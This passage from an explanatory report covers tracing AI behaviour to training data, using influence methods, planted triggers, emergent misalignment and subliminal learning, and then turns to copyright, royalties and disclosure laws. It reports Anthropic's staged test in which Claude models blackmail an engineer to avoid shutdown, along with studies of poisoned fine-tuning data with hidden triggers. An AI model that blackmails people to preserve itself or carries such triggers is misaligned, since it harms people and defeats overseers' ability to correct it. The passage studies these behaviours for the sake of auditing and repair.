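4. Remove or rewrite the top group and retrain from the same starting point, with several seeds.
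5. Do the same to a random group of equal size.
6. Compare the retrained models on the behaviour and on other abilities.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, described audits of this kind on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first tried their methods on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model fine-tuned on the mixture gave harmful answers to general questions. Each method then chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove:

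| How the examples were chosen | Share of the reckless advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The probe is a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, and the judge reads each example and scores it. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected cut misaligned answers by a third, but removing random examples achieved most of that reduction. With 800 answers per model, the remaining gap of 1.8 percentage points is within chance variation. EK-FAC also removed more of the reckless advice than the method in the next row, yet left twice as many misaligned answers, so a method that finds bad examples doesn't necessarily find the ones that cause the behaviour.

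The real audits covered seven habits that OLMo 3 had after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee ranked 25,000 fine-tuning examples for each habit and removed the top 10% or 25%. For every habit except refusal, the removal generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. Although only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", removing the top 10% for that habit did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

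The cause of these habits probably lay outside the fine-tuning data that Rosser and Lee searched. Models fine-tuned only on programming problems developed most of the same habits. OLMo 3 had trained on assistant-style text before fine-tuning, and Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out a character the model had already learned from that text. If so, searching the fine-tuning data would miss the source, just as a closed-set authorship test fails when the true author is not among the candidates. The experiments used only 1% of the fine-tuning set, and most of the habits are harmless, so the result may not hold for every audit.

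One retrained model stopped citing ethical theories, but it also failed to pick up the other habits because its training run had gone badly. On its own, the first change looked like a successful repair. Retraining with several seeds and testing other abilities would expose this kind of false success. An outside auditor would also have to rule out tampering by the developer.

### Concept Influence

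The loss on a sample answer depends on every word in it, including many unrelated to the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

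Their method, published in February 2026, changes the quantity to explain. At each layer, a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that a trait such as "evil" corresponds to a direction in these lists, which researchers can estimate by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. If v is this direction and a(x) the activations for text x, the product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence is the usual influence formula, up to its sign, with this product in place of the loss:

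∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Kowal and colleagues also show that two cheaper methods are rough approximations of it. They timed all of them on 1,000 examples, leaving out the time needed to estimate the curvature H:

| Method | What it scores | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of a training example on the loss for sample answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect of a training example on the trait direction | 1,170 |
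| Projection Difference | How much more the training answer shows the trait than the model's own answer does | 142 |
| Vector Filter | How much the training answer shows the trait | 57 |

For the main test, the team fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was sound, and the other half consisted of extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school maths problems. A language model scored the resulting models from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy. The team then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the models and had them scored again.

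Concept Influence was best at reducing evil in Qwen2.5-7B on all four datasets, but Projection Difference did better on sycophancy with the opinions and medical advice datasets. The methods that need less compute were competitive when the flawed data resembled the trait, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes dataset. A small part of the data could also have most of the effect. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of only about 1, while training on the top-ranked examples alone gave a score about ten times as high.

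Half of the data in these tests was flawed, which makes the search much easier than in most audits. Another test used real conversations, of which 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English ones raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter, the method that needs the least computation, did best here. Training on only the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8, although part of that reduction may come from using less data. The extra computation that Concept Influence needs therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the harmful examples don't look like the behaviour they cause.

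An auditor who uses a trait direction has to know which trait to look for. To avoid this requirement, Kowal and colleagues searched a tiny model with a hidden trigger for internal features that had appeared only after fine-tuning. Using those features as targets, they found the trigger examples without any description of the behaviour.

### Representation-gradient tracing

Representation-gradient tracing, or RepT, starts from a bad answer and needs no trait direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* in October 2025. For each text, RepT records two things at one layer of the model:

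- the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which gives the change in internal state that would make the model more likely to begin that way.

It joins these into one vector, then scores each training example by the cosine similarity between the example's vector and the bad answer's vector.

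The team planted three kinds of bad examples in fine-tuning data: answers to harmful requests, answers that changed in sentiment after the trigger "TY", and false statements that confused silver with sodium. The table gives the percentage of planted examples among the top 100 for Llama-2-7B. LESS and LoGra are gradient methods designed to need less computation than a full influence function:

| Method | Harmful answers | Hidden trigger | False statements |
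|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Influence function | 5.6 | 5.3 | 34.7 |
| LoGra | 14.5 | 4.3 | 39.1 |
| LESS | 42.5 | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| RepT | 99.6 | 99.9 | 93.9 |

RepT is also fast. When the team fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, it took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 for LESS.

These figures are impressive for finding planted examples, but RepT was compared with only six other methods, all of which use gradients of the parameters. A search for "TY" would have found every trigger example with almost no computation, and a judge that reads the data might well have found the harmful answers, as it did in Rosser and Lee's test. The main experiments measure how well RepT recognises bad data, but they don't test whether removing the top-ranked examples and retraining would repair the model. RepT relies on the first token of the answer, so it probably works better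 for refusals, which often differ from compliance at the first word, than for harmful advice that appears halfway through a reply.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared three ways of acting on the same ranking. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to support a behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to oppose it most. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts and replaced the answers. Random groups got the same treatment. These are safety scores for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The score without any change was 84.1, and higher is safer:

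| Change | Examples predicted to support refusal | Examples predicted to oppose refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Double the weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

The ranking did not predict the effect of deletion. Removing the supporting examples should have lowered the score and removing the opposing ones should have raised it, but both removals gave 82.5. Doubling the weight of either group moved the score opposite to the predicted direction. Rewriting the answers as compliance had a far larger effect, which was largest for the examples predicted to support refusal.

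The advantage of rewriting was clearer for the study's main behaviour, declining to answer unanswerable questions. The same model originally declined 46.9% of them. Rewriting a random 2.5% of the examples raised this to 50.2%, while rewriting the two influential groups raised it to 59.7% and 63.3%. After the repair, however, the model also declined more questions that it should have answered. In the safety experiment, rewriting the supporting examples as refusals halved the score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

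An influence ranking can therefore help developers choose which training examples to rewrite with better answers, even when it doesn't predict the effect of deleting them. But a successful rewrite doesn't show that the old answers caused the problem, because the new answers teach something the data lacked. The new answers probably work best at both ends of the ranking because the prompts there concern the behaviour. A developer can fix the behaviour without knowing whether the old answers caused it, but a provenance claim requires evidence that they did.

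Whole documents may also be too large a unit for tracing harmful behaviour. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues examined toxic language in a small model. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised the most suspect 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

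### When reading the examples does not help

An auditor who reads the top-ranked examples to see what they have in common can miss the cause of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, may start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. One of the flawed maths answers that Kowal and colleagues used is about a girl who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer says she sold 96 in May. A reader would see an arithmetic mistake, but nothing to suggest that such examples could make a model more evil.

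A common explanation is that the model learned from its pretraining text how malicious characters behave, and that fine-tuning it to give bad answers of any kind makes it act more like one. If so, the fine-tuning examples trigger the behaviour, but its content comes from the pretraining text. Ranking the fine-tuning data can then identify the trigger without explaining why it works.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports this difficulty. The researchers used influence scores to find examples that raised or lowered the rate of misalignment when they retrained on them, but they could not convincingly explain what distinguished those examples. Wrong and assertive advice tended to have more influence, yet filtering the data by these qualities worked less well than filtering by the scores. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an explanation that fits one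 model's examples may not fit another's.

Subliminal learning is even harder to trace, because the training data have no visible relation to the trait the model picks up. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a second model on them, and it came to prefer owls too. A misaligned model could pass on its misalignment in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

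A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student both begin with parameters θ₀, and that learning the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of this movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

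ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

If the student and teacher start from the same model, a small step of imitation never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and usually moves it the same way, whatever the input is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from a different model, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

A keyword search, a judge or a human reader would find only numbers in such data. Gradients could in principle be used to detect the effect, but if every sequence contributes about equally, removing the highest-ranked 10% will have no more effect than removing a random 10%. The auditor would do better to treat the teacher model as the source, which requires a record of the model that wrote each example. The auditor could then retrain without the suspected teacher's data, or retrain on an unrelated model's answers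 to the same prompts.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In one of Anthropic's staged tests, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributed the behaviour to training on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

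The longer technical version is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as though the model had stopped playing the character it learned in safety training. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, and a larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's principles reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic adds that a scaled-down version of its later alignment training, run on a smaller model, lowered the rate only slightly.

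The name change and the scaled-down run suggest that the behaviour came from pretraining and that later training failed to remove it. The stories show that fiction can change the behaviour, but this doesn't establish that fiction caused it. Conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas also reduced the average rate in three tests, from 22% to about 1%. The published experiments include no model trained without the suspected text, so they can't distinguish the effect of stories about evil AI from that of, say, thrillers about human blackmailers.

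In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had reported a removal experiment on models of their own. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents, about 1% of the training text, described AIs in situations like those in the first set of questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

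| Training text | Questions that matched the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Anthropic's general idea, because removing text about AI made misaligned choices less common. The third row is weak evidence. Guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may only mean that the model's answers became closer to random. There was also no rise on the other questions.

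The experiment lacks two controls that a full audit would include. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including neutral discussion of AI, but there was no comparison model trained with a random 9.3% removed. Each condition also had only one model, because a run took about 20,000 hours of computation on a high-end graphics processor. The error bars therefore show how results vary with the wording of the questions, but not between training runs with different random seeds.

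After all four models received the same fine-tuning, however, the one pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the one pretrained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. The same text can therefore make a behaviour more likely in a pretrained model and less likely after fine-tuning. Claude had extensive further training before it resorted to blackmail in a test, so the experiment makes Anthropic's explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

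## Attribution in copyright, payment and disclosure

The owner of a copyrighted work may not have to prove that the work had any effect on the model, because a developer normally has to copy a work to train on it. Tracing the cause is necessary, however, for a developer who wants to stop a model from blackmailing people and has to find out which data led to the behaviour.

### Access, copying and similarity

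A work that resembles another by coincidence does not infringe US copyright. A copyright owner who sues therefore has to prove that the defendant copied from the owner's work, and that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. Copyright protects wording, melodies and pictures, but not facts, ideas or a general style. Direct proof of copying is rare, so courts also accept evidence that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or copy it, and that the similarities suggest copying.

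An attribution method can therefore rank claims in the opposite order from a court. Suppose that only Dana Holt's article named the bridge's designer, and the chatbot gives the name in different words from hers. The article had a large effect on the output, but the chatbot took only a fact from it. If the chatbot instead recites 200 words of the article after training on it and its forty reposts, removing any one copy would not change the output, but the copyright claim would be far stronger.

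*ARIA* (2026), a framework for testing attribution in music, points out that existing methods give each training song a single score, which doesn't show which musical aspects mattered. Copyright protects melody but not genre, and a song might score highly for either.

Attribution decay seems to offer developers a defence. If removing a work from the training data leaves a picture unchanged, they can argue that the model would have produced it without that work. Gifford told MIT that the finding is relevant to whether outputs are derivative works (adaptations that need the original owner's permission). He also said that companies should change their models so they can show that the outputs are not derivative.

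In copyright, access means having had the opportunity to see or hear a work. A songwriter who owned a recording had access to it even if they would have written the same tune without it. Likewise, a developer's records establish access if they list a work in the training set, however much or little the work affected any one output.

Evidence that removing a work from the training set doesn't change the output is more relevant to whether a similarity came from copying. Grimmelmann told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would reliably distinguish copying from coincidence. A removal test can miss copying if other copies of the work remain in the training set, so a developer who relies on one should have to remove every copy and close adaptation together.

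Proof of access isn't enough to win the case, however, since a developer that trains on much of the web has had access to almost all of it. In *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* (May 2026), a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that training a model on the claimants' works made its outputs derivative works. Lemley and Cooper explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that a derivative work, like a copy, must be substantially similar to the original.

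### When a model contains a copy

A model might be an illegal copy of a work it was trained on, even if it never outputs that work. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. A computer file qualifies even though it contains only ones and zeros. A model's parameters are also stable, but they encode probabilities, and the same prompt can produce a passage from the work on one attempt and something else on the next.

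Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if extracting the work takes relatively little effort. They compare three situations:

- Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book every time if the software searches for the most probable text. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call this a copy.
- Meta trained its Llama models on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but the same procedure did not reproduce the book. The model did mention characters whom the prompt had not named. Lemley and Cooper see no copy in any meaningful legal sense.
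- Some passages appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably holds ingredients for the work, not a copy.

They argue that, in the last group, the other 999 attempts also produce text. If the model stores the one matching passage, it would seem to store the other 999 texts too, and by the same reasoning more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody would say that Microsoft Word contains every novel because it can produce any of them.

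Lemley and Cooper themselves raise a good objection to this. A memorised passage might have a probability of one in a thousand, while each alternative has a probability of one in a hundred million. Software that searches for the most probable continuation may then return the passage every time. Whether extraction is "straightforward" can therefore depend on a software setting. It also depends on the state of research, so one court might find that a model contains no copy, and a court might find a few years later that the unchanged model does.

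*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) sets a lower threshold, requiring only that reproduction be likely enough to rule out coincidence. Lemley and Cooper accept this as a test of memorisation but think the law requires more. The U.S. Copyright Office takes the broadest view, that anything contained in a model's parameters is a fixed copy.

Whether a model contains a copy of a work matters most for developers who publish their models, because every download would then make another copy. A court could also order the model destroyed. But the developer could still argue that the copying was trivial or that it was fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on outputs. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients when the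 article came out.

### What courts have decided

More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. These are some of the rulings that Lemley and Cooper describe:

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (Delaware, 2025) | Copying legal summaries to train a research tool was not fair use, mainly because Ross was building a competing product |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (California, 2025) | Copying books to train a language model was fair use |
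| *Kadrey v. Meta* (California, 2025) | The same, but the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, 2025, under appeal) | OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (England, 2025) | The image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures |

The German and English rulings do not necessarily conflict, because the courts had different evidence about different kinds of model. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), the Munich litigation depended on whether training items could be reproduced from the model. The US music cases also concern how companies obtained the recordings, what copies they made during training, and the effect on the market. Evidence for these questions comes mostly from download records, internal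 messages and sales figures, and influence scores would add little.

*Bartz* shows how much the records can matter. The judge did not extend fair use to the pirated books Anthropic kept in a central library, and in 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Eligibility for payment depended mainly on whether a book was among the downloaded files, not on whether Claude had learned from it.

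### Paying by similarity, influence or use

A payment scheme has to use the evidence to set each recipient's share, so a yes-or-no answer is not enough. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a study of music generation, distinguishes schemes that estimate a training song's influence from those that search for songs resembling the output and those that record which songs went into a particular generation. Companies have begun to offer some of these. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence inside the model, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide money according to each contributor's share of the dataset.

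Each basis for payment requires a different kind of check:

| Basis for payment | What it measures | What an outside auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | How much a supplier contributed | The list of training files |
| Similarity | How much the output resembles a work | The output, the catalogue and the comparison software |
| Influence | How much the output depended on a work | The model, the training data and often the training log |
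| Recorded inputs | Which works the system used for this output | A trustworthy log of each request |

Sony is developing a tool to flag copyrighted music in AI-generated songs. According to TechRepublic's *Sony Develops Tech To Flag Copyrighted Music in AI-Generated Songs*, it analyses the training data if the AI model's developer cooperates and otherwise compares the song with existing catalogues. This comparison measures similarity, so the tool could give different results for the same song depending on whether the developer cooperates.

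An advantage of similarity is that people can judge it for themselves. Julia Barnett and Bryan Pardo of Northwestern University ranked training clips by their similarity to generated music, and their rankings largely agreed with listeners' judgements. *Centering Sound Artists in Generative Music* (2024), also from Northwestern, describes an interface they were building to show users the training clips closest to a new piece. A musician could then decide whether to credit someone, rework the piece or abandon it, without needing proof that the clips influenced the output.

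### The same fee, divided three ways

Suppose that a chatbot developer sets aside $1,000 for paragraphs about the Eastmere flood and shares it among three suppliers. The paragraphs read most like the *Courier*'s reports, but they take their least predictable details from a local history site. These scores are invented:

| Supplier | Similarity score | Payment by similarity | Influence score | Payment by influence | Articles supplied | Payment by share of dataset |
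|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eastmere Courier* | 6 | $600 | 2 | $200 | 2,000 | $200 |
| News agency | 3 | $300 | 3 | $300 | 7,500 | $750 |
| Local history site | 1 | $100 | 5 | $500 | 500 | $50 |

Even perfect accuracy would not make these payments match, because they reward different things. The suppliers would have to choose one in the contract.

Two methods can rank suppliers in the same order but produce different payments. Squaring each similarity score, for example, keeps the order but raises the *Courier*'s payment from $600 to $783. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would not change how a fixed fee is divided, but it would multiply the total payment by 1,000 under a contract that paid a set amount per point. Influence scores can also be negative, so the contract has to specify what happens to a supplier whose work made the output less likely.

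In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an audio generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time. They compared the real effects on 200 outputs with the scores from two influence methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK. The methods were about equally good at ranking, but the ratio of scores to real effects differed between them by a factor of roughly a thousand. For six artists under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK, the scores tended to move in the opposite direction from the real effects.

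The team then worked out how much of an artist's pay should depend on such scores. They define informativeness, I, as the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the measured one. If the measurement error is random, I lies between 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Their recommended royalty rate is

ρ = I / α

where α measures how much the artist dislikes unpredictable income, and the rate can't go below 0 or above 1. With random error, I equals S/(1 + S), where S is the ratio of signal to noise. The median artist had a ratio of about 0.05, which gives an I of about 0.048. If α is 2, the royalty rate is only 2.4%, and nearly all of the artist's pay should come from a fixed fee.

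At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to be better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, on a model that generates melodies and harmonies as symbols, none of the 100 artists did. The team estimates that closing half the gap to perfect attribution would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

The formula assumes that matching pay to contribution is worthwhile in itself. The same paper proves that a platform that cared only about profit would choose a fixed fee even if the scores were perfect, because artists would want compensation for the risk of a royalty. The case for royalties therefore rests partly on fairness, or on the incentive they give artists to supply better work.

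Zhang and colleagues score whole catalogues. If songs were scored individually, an artist with several similar songs could lose credit because one song can replace another. But they assume that no two catalogues overlap. Forty websites that reposted Holt's article would each appear as a separate supplier, and a payment scheme would have to establish who owned the text before paying anyone.

### Songs that earn money from every output

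Some training songs get high influence scores for almost everything a model generates. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four music models, each fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second segments. The study divided every score into a global part common to all 480 outputs, a part common to a group of outputs, and a part specific to one output. The global part accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and method, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance.

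A scheme that paid by raw score would keep rewarding the same songs whatever users asked for. This may not be a mistake, because the segments with the highest global scores seem to help the model as a whole. When the team removed the top 10% of segments by global score and fine-tuned again, outputs in general became less probable than after a random removal. Han and colleagues think payment for the global part of the score would resemble a general fee for training more than a royalty on a particular song.

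Paying for the part specific to one output is harder, because the result depends on how the analyst first groups the outputs. With simple gradient methods, switching from grouping by genre to grouping by patterns in the scores changed about half of the 50 highest-ranked segments. With the other methods, it changed between 20% and 36%. Two honest auditors using the same model and influence method could therefore pay different musicians if they grouped the outputs differently.

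Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, by Sony-affiliated researchers, describes a small network trained to imitate a slower influence method. The network attributes a generated image in milliseconds, less time than it takes to generate the image, so a platform could score every output. Faster scoring does not settle what the scores should measure or how accurate they need to be.

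Payment may not require perfectly accurate attribution. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that music royalties already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. But a sample of radio broadcasts, though imprecise, estimates how often stations played a song, which the parties can define and check. There is no equally simple count for checking estimates of a training source's influence on an output.

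Verification matters because both sides have reasons to distort the scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that artists who report their own scores could gain by making those scores look steadier than they are, and that no contract of the kind studied can prevent this. The researchers suggest using outside auditors, such as collecting societies, which would need access to the model.

### What disclosure laws reveal

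A disclosure law could let Holt learn whether a developer had used the article, and no one would have to test the model. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary covers, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted or licensed material.

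The law does not require a list of individual works. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories such as public material, data from partnerships and information from users. An illustrator might learn from a summary that a developer used a certain dataset, but would then have to search that dataset for their own work.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech and would expose trade secrets. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28. The duty to publish remains in force during the appeal.

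The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, usually the top 10% by amount of content. Holt might find the *Courier*'s website listed, but not the article, and a small newspaper could easily fall outside the top 10%. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and the Act as passed gave providers until August 2027 for models already on the market.

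Journalists have provided more detail than either law requires. *The Atlantic*'s AI Watchdog project lets musicians search for their songs among millions of tracks in four datasets used for AI music. Mixmag notes, however, that companies may leave out some works when they train. A listed song is therefore evidence that a company could have used it, but only a record of the training run would show that it did.

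### Records made during training

A training record can be better than a test of the finished model for showing that a work was used. Evidence in the lawsuit established that Meta had used *Sandman Slim*, although attempts to extract its text from the model failed. Records can be false or incomplete, but they don't depend on how strongly the model memorised a work.

Systems that search the web can also record their sources while answering. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) explains how Claude divides the pages it retrieves into numbered passages and cites the ones that support its answer. The paper also cites a study in which leading search-enabled models gave no source for more than 30% of answers. Such a citation identifies a page that supports a statement, and a log can prove that the system retrieved the page, but neither shows what the model learned in training.

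A list of files cannot show that the flood paragraph would have been different without Holt's article. Even to prove that the developer used the article, Holt would need an entry giving the article's web address, the date it was collected, a hash of its text, and whether it passed filtering and entered the final training run. Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to publish such entries.
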